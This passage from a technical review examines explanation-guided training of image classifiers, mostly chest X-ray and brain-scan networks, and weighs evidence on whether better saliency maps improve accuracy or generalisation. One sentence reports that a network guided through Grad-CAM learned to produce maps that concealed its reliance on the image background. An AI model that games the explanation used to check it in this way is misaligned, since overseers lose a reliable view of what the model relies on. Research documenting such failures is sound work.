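The maps also improved less than the main focus score suggests. Faruqui and Dubey counted a box as covered if strong evidence reached at least 1% of its area. For ViT-B/16, the share of boxes covered rose only from 53.9% to 54.8%, although the share of the map inside boxes rose tenfold. Their loss allows this because, if a patient has two boxed nodules, it doesn't penalize the network for putting all its evidence on one. Guidance also helped least when a box was much smaller than one cell of the map, as with some cases of pulmonary fibrosis. In one Swin-B example, evidence for cardiomegaly extended onto the blank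 border that pads the image.

Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM for both training and scoring, and they acknowledge that better agreement with the boxes does not prove that the diagnosis depends on those regions.

*Attention-guided classification and tumor localization of combined hepatocellular-cholangiocarcinoma* (Liang, Cazier and colleagues, 2026) also reported much better maps without a clear gain in diagnosis. The study guided a network for liver cancer slides with attention maps from a simpler network, and used pathologists' outlines only to score the result. The ratio of attention inside tumours to attention outside rose from 3.04 to 5.66 for one cancer and from 1.75 to 6.50 for another. F1, averaged over the three types of cancer, fell slightly from 0.880 to 0.872. Because the pathologists' outlines were not used in training, the better focus was more than a fit to the simpler network's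 maps.

The other study, *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), also guided a separate map for each finding, using a transformer trained to detect four findings in chest X-rays. Its results are averages over five training runs. Expert masks raised AUC from 88.1% to 88.4%, but the correlation between predicted and true labels fell from 57.5% to 56.3%. Shu and colleagues also tried a loss that needs no expert masks and penalises similarity between the maps for different findings. This loss raised AUC to 89.3%. Adding the expert masks to it did not raise AUC further, but it produced the highest correlation, 58.3%. Keeping the maps for different findings distinct may therefore help classification more than placing each map correctly.

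### Loss designs and guidance weights for single findings

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) separately studied seven of the 14 findings that they later guided together. For each finding, they trained convolutional networks to detect it, using equal numbers of positive and negative X-rays from VinDr-CXR. They compared seven designs of the guidance loss and an unguided version at four guidance weights, for a total of 224 networks across the seven findings.

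The designs differ in the score that Grad-CAM explains. Let z₁ and z₀ be the network's raw scores for "present" and "absent". Three designs use the difference z₁ − z₀, its absolute value and its square, respectively. Three more use the same quantities computed from the two probabilities, and the last uses z₁ alone. The penalty is again the share of strong evidence outside the boxes, but here "strong" means the top half of the map's values.

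The published formula sets these values to one and all others to zero before computing the penalty. This loss could not train a network, because a slight change in the map would usually leave the ones and zeros unchanged, so the gradient would be zero. The software presumably kept the original values, as the formula for 14 findings does.

Accuracy differed little between designs, and its median stayed about the same at every guidance weight. But at higher weights, mean accuracy fell and results varied more, so strong guidance harmed some networks. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the whole map fell inside the boxes, but the evidence appeared in fewer boxes. Doctors might therefore prefer weak guidance if they want to see every possible abnormality, or strong guidance if they want few distractions.

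Faruqui and Dubey recommend the squared difference of raw scores, which gave the most consistent maps. They suggest raw scores provide more informative gradients than probabilities, which hardly change when the network is confident.

The algebra casts doubt on this explanation. If d = z₁ − z₀, the gradient of d² is 2d times the gradient of d, and the factor 2d is the same at every position in the map. When d is positive, rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes this factor. The difference between the two probabilities depends only on d and increases with d, so its gradient is also a positive multiple of the gradient of d. All six designs based on a difference should therefore produce the same map whenever the network correctly favours "present".

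They can produce different maps when the network misses a finding. Then d is negative, and taking the square or the absolute value reverses the sign of the gradient, so the map shows evidence against the finding. Apart from these cases, the differences between the six designs must come from the rounding of tiny gradients or from chance variation in training. One network was trained for each combination of finding, design and weight, so chance could easily account for some of the differences. The design that uses z₁ alone does explain a different quantity, and its maps were poor on every measure.

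### Guidance when labelled images are few

With few labelled images, a network is more likely to find a pattern that fits them by accident. Suppose an image can have any of 100 irrelevant features, each present in half of all images by chance. With three images from each of two classes, a given feature has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the classes perfectly, so about three of the 100 will do so. With ten images from each class, that chance falls to about 1 in 524,000. A mask that excludes most irrelevant features should therefore help most when labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that guidance rules out networks that fit the labels but rely on the wrong regions.

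They tested guidance on networks designed to learn from a few examples. The network converts every image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for the labelled examples of each class to get a prototype. It then compares a new image with each prototype:

probability of class k = exp(−distance to prototype k, squared) / the sum of the same term over all classes

If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%. The training loss also includes the Dice loss between the Grad-CAM map and the expert's mask of the relevant region, with a guidance weight of 0.1.

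The test used three classes from each of three collections: BraTS brain scans with outlined tumours, VinDr-CXR chest X-rays, and chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. The table gives the best accuracy for each number of labelled examples per class.

| Images | Examples per class | Unguided accuracy (%) | Guided accuracy (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 1 | 75.23 | 79.00 | +3.77 |
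| Brain scans | 3 | 84.67 | 89.23 | +4.56 |
| Brain scans | 5 | 89.21 | 92.05 | +2.84 |
| VinDr-CXR | 1 | 42.18 | 41.75 | −0.43 |
| VinDr-CXR | 3 | 54.26 | 56.49 | +2.23 |
| VinDr-CXR | 5 | 56.21 | 76.12 | +19.91 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 1 | 40.83 | 39.42 | −1.41 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 3 | 44.61 | 42.95 | −1.66 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 5 | 51.00 | 62.08 | +11.08 |

On both sets of chest X-rays, guidance helped most with five examples per class, and with one example it did not help or did slight harm. However, these are only the examples used to build each prototype. Training builds prototypes hundreds of times from different images, so even the "one example" network learns from many. A direct test of whether guidance helps most when images are scarce would train guided and unguided networks on collections of different sizes.

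The results with three examples are also uncertain. An earlier version, *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning for Medical Image Diagnosis* (Uddin, Wang and Santosh, 2025), reported 73.29% with guidance and 50.65% without on VinDr-CXR, a gain of about 23 points instead of 2. Wang and colleagues repeat the 73.29% figure when comparing guidance weights, but their table of best results gives 56.49% for the same number of examples.

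The guidance weight mattered much more in the tests by Uddin and colleagues than it had for Faruqui and Dubey. Accuracy on brain scans was 77.09% without guidance, 83.61% at a weight of 0.1 and only 52.41% at a weight of 1. The Dice loss may be part of the reason, because it still penalises a map that is inside the mask but does not fill it.

The choice of attribution map also affected the results. Wang and colleagues repeated the brain scan test with integrated gradients and with SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by averaging its effect over different combinations of the other regions. They measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the mask divided by the total area the two covered together.

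| Guidance on brain scans | Accuracy (%) | Overlap of map and mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.21 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 92.05 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.21 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 85.35 | 0.53 |

Guidance through integrated gradients improved the overlap almost as much as guidance through Grad-CAM, but accuracy fell below that of the unguided network, so better overlap was not enough to improve diagnosis. Guidance through Grad-CAM raised accuracy by a modest 2.4 points on average over five training runs, with a p-value close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

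### A control with permuted maps

To check whether the location of the guidance mattered, Wang and colleagues randomly permuted the Grad-CAM maps before comparing them with the masks.

| Training | Brain scans, accuracy (%) | Brain scans, overlap | VinDr-CXR, accuracy (%) | VinDr-CXR, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 89.21 | 0.42 | 56.21 | 0.35 |
| Guided | 92.05 | 0.61 | 76.12 | 0.57 |
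| Permuted maps | 84.22 | 0.28 | 60.36 | 0.23 |

They conclude that guidance must rest on clinical knowledge, because permuted maps gave worse results. On the brain scans, this control did lower accuracy by 5 points. On VinDr-CXR, however, it raised accuracy by 4.2 points over the unguided network, even though its maps overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes. About a fifth of the 20-point gain from guidance could therefore come from the extra loss itself, whatever region it favours. The rest seems to depend on matching the right regions.

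The control may also do more than remove information. If the program shuffled the values within each map, the expected overlap with the mask would depend only on their average size. The Dice loss would then reward strong evidence everywhere, which could itself explain the lower accuracy on brain scans. A fairer control would leave the map alone and give each image the mask of another image.

Neither version would test whether guidance matters more when labels are few, because that requires running the control at several training set sizes. The contrast with Faruqui and Dubey is consistent with this idea, since they trained on 12,000 VinDr-CXR images and saw only small changes in micro-F1. But they also used different networks, a different guidance loss and 14 findings instead of three, any of which could explain the contrast.

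Wang and colleagues also used the masks to choose which images to train on, favouring those where the network's prediction was uncertain or its explanation map differed from the expert's mask. Training on 680 brain scans chosen this way gave an accuracy of 76.85%, compared with 58.01% for scans chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty alone gave 72.25%, so the masks added 4.6 percentage points. The method needs an expert's mask for every candidate image before selection, so it can reduce the amount of training but not the amount of annotation.

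Work on rare diseases gives more direct evidence that guidance helps when labels are few. In *Class Attention to Regions of Lesion for Imbalanced Medical Image Recognition*, Zhuang, Cai and colleagues (2023) used boxes only for the rarest class in each of two image collections. Their loss rewards evidence inside the box up to a set average and penalises evidence outside it. In the chest X-ray collection, the rarest class was lung opacity, with only 105 of about 15,000 images. Guidance raised the share of these cases that the network found from 7.4% to 31.1%. In the skin photograph collection, the share found for the rarest class, a benign growth called dermatofibroma, rose from 52.2% to 73.9%.

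The skin result is less impressive in absolute terms because the test set had only about 23 images of dermatofibroma, of which the network found 17 with guidance, up from 12. Some common conditions also became slightly harder for the network to recognise. Giving rare cases more weight does not fully explain the gain. When Zhuang and colleagues used this weighting without boxes, the network found 11.1% of the rare X-ray cases, and adding guidance raised this to 45.0%.

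## The sceptical case: better maps without better generalisation

Most of the medical studies so far have tested guided networks on images from the same collection as the training images. A shortcut usually still works in such a test, so a network could stop using it without becoming more accurate. The gain in accuracy should appear at a hospital where the shortcut fails. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this by building data sets in which a shortcut that predicts one label during training predicts the opposite label during testing. They expected guidance to improve both maps and accuracy, but came to doubt that maps can reveal poor generalisation.

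They argue that if a network fails on new data because it relies on the wrong region, correcting its map should raise its accuracy, and raising its accuracy by some other method should improve its map. They found exceptions to both predictions in real X-rays.

### Five methods that use the same mask

All five methods use a mask that marks the relevant region and treat the rest of the image as irrelevant. One is Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients. Another, GradMask, minimises

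GradMask loss = ‖(1 − M) · ∂|s₁ − s₀|/∂x‖₂

where M is 1 in the relevant region and 0 elsewhere, s₁ and s₀ are the network's raw scores for "disease" and "no disease", and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares.

The two penalties differ most when the predicted probability of disease, p, is near 50%. GradMask penalises the gradient of s₁ − s₀, while Ross and colleagues penalise that gradient multiplied by (1 − 2p). At a probability of 99%, the two gradients are almost the same size. At 50%, Ross and colleagues' penalty is zero however strongly the network's scores depend on the background, while GradMask still penalises that dependence.

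The other three methods use a second version of each image, in which a program shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region. This destroys any shapes there but keeps the same range of brightness. Activation matching, or ActDiff, penalises the distance between the features o that the network computes from the two versions:

ActDiff loss = ‖o(shuffled image) − o(original image)‖₂

If the features are (2, 5, 1) for the original image and (2, 1, 1) for the shuffled version, the loss is 4, all from the second feature, which evidently depends on the background. The adversarial method trains a second network to identify from the features whether the first network received the original or the shuffled version, and trains the first network to produce features that make this harder to identify. The simplest method trains only on shuffled images and tests on ordinary ones.

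Viviano and colleagues trained the same convolutional network ten times with each method. They scored each map by keeping its strongest pixels, as many as the mask contains, and dividing the area these pixels shared with the mask by the combined area, the same overlap measure that Wang and colleagues used. They scored maps from input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blanks out one square of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

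### Artificial images

In the first experiment, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box always appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The test images reversed this, so a network that relied on the box would score an AUC of 0, as the ordinary network did.

Every guided method avoided this failure. ActDiff and the adversarial method learned to count the crosses, but models with either of the two gradient penalties trained erratically and never reached the best accuracy. Across all runs, better overlap correlated with higher AUC, which is consistent with the case for guidance.

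One exception was the network trained on shuffled backgrounds, which generalised well even though its integrated gradients still highlighted the box. This network had never seen an intact box during training, so it could not have learned which corner went with which answer.

### An enlarged heart and a misleading hospital

The task in the second experiment was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and 90% of those without it came from NIH. The validation and test sets reversed these shares.

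A network that recognised only the hospital would score 0.10 on the test set. It would rank a sick patient above a healthy one only when the sick patient came from PadChest and the healthy one from NIH, which happens in 1% of pairs (10% × 10%). In another 18% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital. These ties count half, so they add the remaining 0.09.

The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks trained on these collections had relied on the patient's shoulder.

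| Training | AUC with the shortcut | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, occlusion | AUC without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
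| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the AUC. Training on shuffled backgrounds gave the highest AUC but improved overlap on only one of the three maps. Without the shortcut, GradMask still improved the maps but raised the AUC by only 0.01.

The gains with the shortcut are small. The standard deviation of the AUC across runs was 0.05 for ordinary training and 0.09 for shuffled backgrounds, so the gain of 0.07 is only about twice its standard error. It is also less than a third of the 0.23 by which the shortcut lowered the AUC.

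### Pneumonia and a misleading view

The sceptics' clearest result comes from the third experiment. The network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the X-ray view, meaning the direction in which the beam had passed through the patient. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in testing 90% came from the other. Radiologists' boxes around the pneumonia served as the mask of relevant regions.

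| Training | AUC with the shortcut | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, occlusion | AUC without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
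| Shuffled background | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its maps got worse on all three measures. GradMask had the best overlap on input gradients. It also stopped the network from being systematically wrong, but its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing, so a doctor could not use the result.

The correlation between AUC and input-gradient overlap across the six rows of each table is about 0.4 for the enlarged heart and −0.2 for pneumonia, but six points are too few to establish either correlation. Viviano and colleagues plotted every run separately and found no positive relationship in the real X-rays.

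Without the shortcut, no method improved on ordinary training, and training with shuffled backgrounds left the network no better than chance. The boxes may partly explain this, because healthy X-rays have none. If training shuffled each healthy image entirely, the network could learn to recognise pneumonia by the presence of an unshuffled patch, a cue that would be useless on ordinary X-rays.

### Why the map and the accuracy can separate

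Viviano and colleagues suggest that some shortcuts lie inside the mask. A different view changes the appearance of the lungs themselves, so a network confined to the lungs could still detect the view. A mask can specify which region the network should use, but not which property of that region. The coloured digits on which the input-gradient penalty failed posed the same problem.

They also point out that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are sharper, and a filter learns to respond to sharp rib edges inside the mask. In a new image, the filter will also respond to sharp edges at the shoulder, and the map will highlight the shoulder even though training never rewarded evidence there. Shuffling the background pixels also leaves their average brightness unchanged, so a hospital with brighter images overall will still have brighter backgrounds.

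Third, the map may not reflect what the network uses. Overlap with a mask would then predict little, even if every shortcut had a clear location.

### Objections to the experiments

Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets were small and their shifts extreme. Few hospitals would see a shortcut reverse completely. The circular mask is also a poor guide to where a cardiologist looks. If the circle covered half of the image, a random map would score an overlap of about 0.33. If the heart filled a tenth of the image, a map that highlighted everything in the circle except the heart would still score about 0.67. The experiment therefore tested whether networks avoid the edges of an X-ray, which is a weaker requirement than focusing on clinically relevant regions.

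The tuning raises a more serious problem. Each method's learning rate and guidance weight were selected in a search based on validation performance. For the input-gradient penalty, the selected weight was 0.0001 in both shortcut experiments, the lowest value allowed, whereas Ross and colleagues had usually needed about 1,000. These networks were almost unguided, so their results provide little evidence about the penalty. The AUC of 0.57 may be due to a learning rate about twelve times lower than the ordinary network's. The penalty still did not help in a separate test with the weight fixed at 1, but that weight is also far below 1,000.

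ActDiff's results are even harder to interpret. Without the hospital shortcut, its AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when Viviano and colleagues widened their search to include penalty weights as low as 10⁻¹⁶, which effectively turns the guidance off. In the pneumonia experiment with the shortcut, the wider search gave a weight of about 10⁻¹² and an AUC of 0.71, slightly above the 0.68 obtained with a weight of 1.6. Viviano and colleagues suspect that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the boxes are small.

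But a penalty reduced to a trillionth of its size should barely affect training. Much of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than the ordinary network's. If so, the result no longer shows that guidance can work without correcting the map. It still shows that one network can generalise far better than another and have a worse map, which casts doubt on maps as a diagnostic tool.

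Choosing the weight would also be difficult in practice. When the validation data contained the same shortcut as the training data, the guided networks for detecting an enlarged heart scored between 0.93 and 0.98 in validation but between 0.59 and 0.78 in testing. For pneumonia, every method scored below 0.50 in testing. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital, and note that developers can collect such data without knowing what the shortcut is.

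### Random and irrelevant masks

If guidance sometimes raises accuracy without improving focus, the extra loss may help for another reason. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) investigated this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, using networks that answer questions about photographs. They studied HINT, the ranking method of Selvaraju and colleagues, and a similar method called SCR, which penalises the network if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one.

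They replaced the human markings with either random ones or irrelevant ones that reversed the importance of every region. The common answers differed between the training and test sets, so a network that guessed from the wording of the question would do badly on the test.

| Markings | HINT, test accuracy (%) | SCR, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
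| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences between human, irrelevant and random markings was statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 90% of them.

Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss works by disrupting training. An ordinary network learns which answers are common for each type of question, and any disturbance makes it forget some of this. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On a second data set, where the common answers stayed the same, forgetting them was a disadvantage, and accuracy fell from 64.4% to about 60%.

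To test the explanation, they dropped the markings and trained the network to score every possible answer zero, alongside the normal loss. Doing this on only 1% of the data raised test accuracy to 48.9%. They recommend that researchers always report training accuracy too, since a network that has learned to look in the right place should not become much worse on its training data.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that such tests are unfair to guidance because many questions concern objects missing from the image data given to the network. The markings can also be poor. In one data set, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 matched by meaning. If over half of the "human" markings are wrong, it is less surprising that random markings perform equally well.

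Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) give a stronger reply in *VisFIS*, showing that human markings can matter. Their method trains a network to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only irrelevant ones, to give irrelevant regions low attribution, and to match its map to the human markings. They tested it on artificial scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, and the common answers in the test set again differed from those in training.

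| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 |
| Ordinary, with random regions hidden | 39.1 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 |
| Gradient penalty of the GradMask type | 37.5 |
| VisFIS, correct masks | 43.8 |
| VisFIS, random masks | 33.3 |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training when it was given random masks, so its gain must depend on the content of the masks. The same happened on two sets of real photographs. The older methods did no better than hiding random regions, which needs no annotation. The sceptics were therefore right about those methods, but not about guidance in general.

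Map quality still predicted little about accuracy. VisFIS had the highest accuracy, but its maps agreed less with the human markings than the ordinary network's did, with an average rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.29. Ying and colleagues also tried to predict the accuracy of about 100 networks on the shifted test set. Accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted data, and adding scores for map quality left this at 0.861.

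Medical studies rarely include such controls, though Wang and colleagues did test permuted maps, which did worse than expert masks. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, trained networks to match the regions that doctors looked at in chest X-rays, and report that ordinary training needed 6.1 times as much data to perform as well. Comparing guided with ordinary training can't show whether this saving came from the doctors' gaze or whether any smooth map of the chest would produce it.

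### Maps as a warning at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether a strange-looking map could alert doctors to a wrong diagnosis. They trained two unguided networks, one convolutional and one transformer, on NIH X-rays and tested them at NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions in total.

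They scored each map by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If 80% of the attribution falls in a chest region that fills half of the image, the score is 1.6. They then measured how well this score separated correct positive findings from false ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps reached 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. In Hanoi, the network's own confidence did better, at 0.69, and much of the map score's apparent success came from differences between findings. Within a single finding, the typical result was 0.53.

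Among findings with similar confidence, the relationship also changed direction between sites. Those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. A warning system that learned from the NIH maps therefore performed worse in Hanoi than one that ignored maps. At all three sites, Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the map score.

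The chest is a large region, so a map can lie entirely inside it and still highlight the wrong organ. Overlap with the exact abnormality might be a better warning, but a radiologist would first have to outline the abnormality, which would make the warning unnecessary. Guided networks might also behave differently from the unguided ones in this test.

### Guided networks at outside hospitals

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024). Their network, ISNet, is penalised during training for attribution outside the lungs, as measured by layer-wise relevance propagation. They trained it to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal X-rays. Images of different diseases came from different hospitals, so the data naturally allowed a network to predict the disease by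 recognising the hospital. The test images came from hospitals not in the training data. ISNet outperformed every other network they tested on this task and on tuberculosis.

In a further test, they added geometric shapes to the background of the training images, using a different shape for each class. The table gives F1, averaged over the classes, on test images with the same shapes as in training, no shapes, or the shape for a wrong class.

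| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| ISNet with gradient-times-input maps | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Grad-CAM guidance | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Separate network removes the background first | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |

An ordinary network trained without the shapes scored only 0.546 on the images without shapes, so ISNet's score of 0.775 suggests that it avoided the natural shortcuts as well as the planted ones. The third row is a control that keeps the same lung masks but replaces ISNet's map with a simpler one, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. With this map, the score on images without shapes fell by 0.23. Viviano and colleagues' disappointing results may therefore reflect the limits of input gradients and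 a circular mask more than those of guidance as a whole.

Even so, the failure of Grad-CAM guidance supports the sceptics' warning about maps. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the guided network learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that hid its use of the background. Removing the background can also fail, as the network that received only the lungs used their borders as a shortcut. However, in an earlier test, *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, removing everything but the lungs raised accuracy at outside hospitals by 4.7%. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that the benefit of such masking depends on both the network and the task.

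A more recent test of expert guidance gave mixed results. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) recorded where eight radiologists and trainees looked in 80 chest X-rays. They blacked out the parts each reader had not looked at and trained networks on these images to grade the severity of lung disease. This changes the training images instead of adding a guidance loss, much like Viviano and colleagues' shuffled backgrounds. They tested the networks on other patients from their own hospital system, Emory, and on two outside collections, averaging results over ten runs of each of seven network designs.

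| Readers | Emory, change in AUC (points) | SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, change in AUC (points) | MIMIC-Eye, change in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (average of eight) | +1.60 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | +4.70 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +4.33 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists, one trainee | +4.12 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | +5.90 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Masks from every group of readers improved performance on the first outside collection. On the second, no group's masks made a statistically significant difference, and masks from a single reader reduced performance. Gains at Emory were also a poor guide to gains elsewhere. The radiologist whose masks raised F1 the most at Emory ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

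The guided networks may have done better because more of each network had adapted to X-rays, rather than because of the readers' gaze. Kittisut and colleagues trained the guided networks in full before fitting their final layers, but trained only the final layers of the unguided networks. Training a third set of networks in full on the same 80 X-rays, with random parts blacked out, would distinguish between the two explanations.

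## The case for training insensitivity directly

A network that ignores a region should give the same answer when that region changes. Researchers can train for this directly by altering the irrelevant part of an input, keeping the label, and penalising the network if its answer gets worse, so the loss needs no attribution map. Viviano and colleagues' activation matching and shuffled backgrounds use the same principle. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that altering inputs is more reliable than penalising gradients, but also prove that it has a weakness of its own.

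### What a gradient penalty misses

Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients limits only the network's response to tiny changes around each training example, so the network may still respond to larger ones. Suppose an irrelevant value x is 0 in every recording from a healthy patient and 1 in every recording from a sick one, and the network's score for disease is 3x² − 2x³. The score is then 0 for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones, so the network can diagnose all of them from x alone. But the slope of the score, 6x − 6x², is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the penalty is zero too.

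Heo and colleagues found this behaviour in a small network that classified points in a plane. Only a point's horizontal position was supposed to matter, so the boundaries between the classes should have been vertical lines. With the gradient penalty, the boundaries were nearly vertical at the training points but curved between them. The boundaries straightened only when the researchers also strongly penalised large network weights, which makes the whole function smoother.

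Their first theorem supports the same argument for a Gaussian process, a statistical model with an explicit setting for how quickly its output can vary. The model has one relevant and one irrelevant feature, and its slope with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, as if the penalty had worked perfectly. According to the theorem, shifting the irrelevant feature by δ still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ × α/β, where α/β is the average of 1/(length scale)². The length scale is the distance over which the output can change appreciably, so making it ten times longer reduces α/β by a factor of 100.

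The penalty therefore works everywhere only if the model is very smooth. Developers can usually smooth a neural network only as a whole, which also weakens its response to relevant features. The proof covers only Gaussian processes and assumes that the shift is much smaller than the distance to any training point, so the evidence for deep networks has to come from experiments.

The second theorem concerns a model trained on altered inputs. It limits how much the output can change when the irrelevant feature shifts:

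change in output ≤ 2C × (α/β) × δ_max × f_max

Here δ_max is the greatest distance between any input and the training data along the irrelevant feature, and f_max is the largest output. C is the largest gap that training leaves, measured as the greatest distance along that feature from any possible input to the nearest one on which the model has a low loss. If the other three quantities are all 1, the output can change by up to 1 when C is 0.5, but by at most 0.1 when C is 0.05. Better training on altered inputs can therefore lower the limit without making the model smoother, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will close the gaps.

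### Three ways to alter the irrelevant region

Heo and colleagues use masks that mark irrelevant regions, and they minimise

total loss = loss on the original input + weight × loss on the altered input

Ideally, the altered input would be the one that raises the loss most while changing each marked value by at most κ. Finding that input exactly is too hard when the model is a deep network, so the researchers tried three approximations.

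The simplest adds random noise to the marked values, leaves the others alone, and averages the loss over several noisy copies.

The second method searches for the alteration that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the marked values and moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls any value that has moved by more than κ back to within κ of its original value. After seven rounds, the network trains on the result. The search can miss the worst alteration because it follows the gradient from a single starting point.

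The third, interval bound propagation, covers every permitted alteration at once. Each marked value x becomes an interval from x − κ to x + κ, and the program calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take. It then computes the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct class still scores highest, no permitted alteration can change the network's answer.

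These bounds can be far too wide. Suppose a relevant value is 1, and a marked value x can range from −1 to 1. One unit computes ReLU(1 + x), another computes ReLU(1 − x), and the score for the correct class is their sum. The score is always 2, because any rise in one unit cancels a fall in the other. Interval arithmetic treats the units separately, so it adds their ranges of 0 to 2 and gives the score a range of 0 to 4. If the other class has a fixed score of 1, the true loss is 0.31, but the loss calculated from these bounds is 1.31, which penalises a network that already ignores x. The excess tends to grow with each layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend this method only for small networks.

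### The problem with many irrelevant values

Heo and colleagues also give an argument against their own approach. In their example, a model predicts a number y from D irrelevant values, each exactly equal to y in the training data, and one relevant value that equals y plus a little noise with variance 1/K. Training adds noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant value to discourage the model from using it. The best linear prediction then gives the relevant value a weight of K/(K + D) and splits the rest among the irrelevant values.

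| Irrelevant values (D) | Weight on the relevant value, K = 10 | Total weight on irrelevant values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Random noise fails here because it averages out. The mean of 1,000 noisy values has a noise variance of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the relevant value, so the model does best by averaging the values it should ignore.

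This matters for long signals. At 500 measurements per second, 1,000 values cover two seconds of one ECG lead, or a sixth of a second across all twelve leads. A mask over a short burst of noise could easily contain that many values.

The calculation assumes that every irrelevant value predicts the answer perfectly and that the noise on each is independent. If training shifted all the irrelevant values by the same random amount, averaging would not remove the noise, and the weight on the relevant value would stay at 0.91 regardless of the number of irrelevant values. A worst-case search would also shift the values together in this linear example, so the proof applies only to random noise. For the other two methods, Heo and colleagues argue more generally that the worst alteration is hard to estimate when many values can change.

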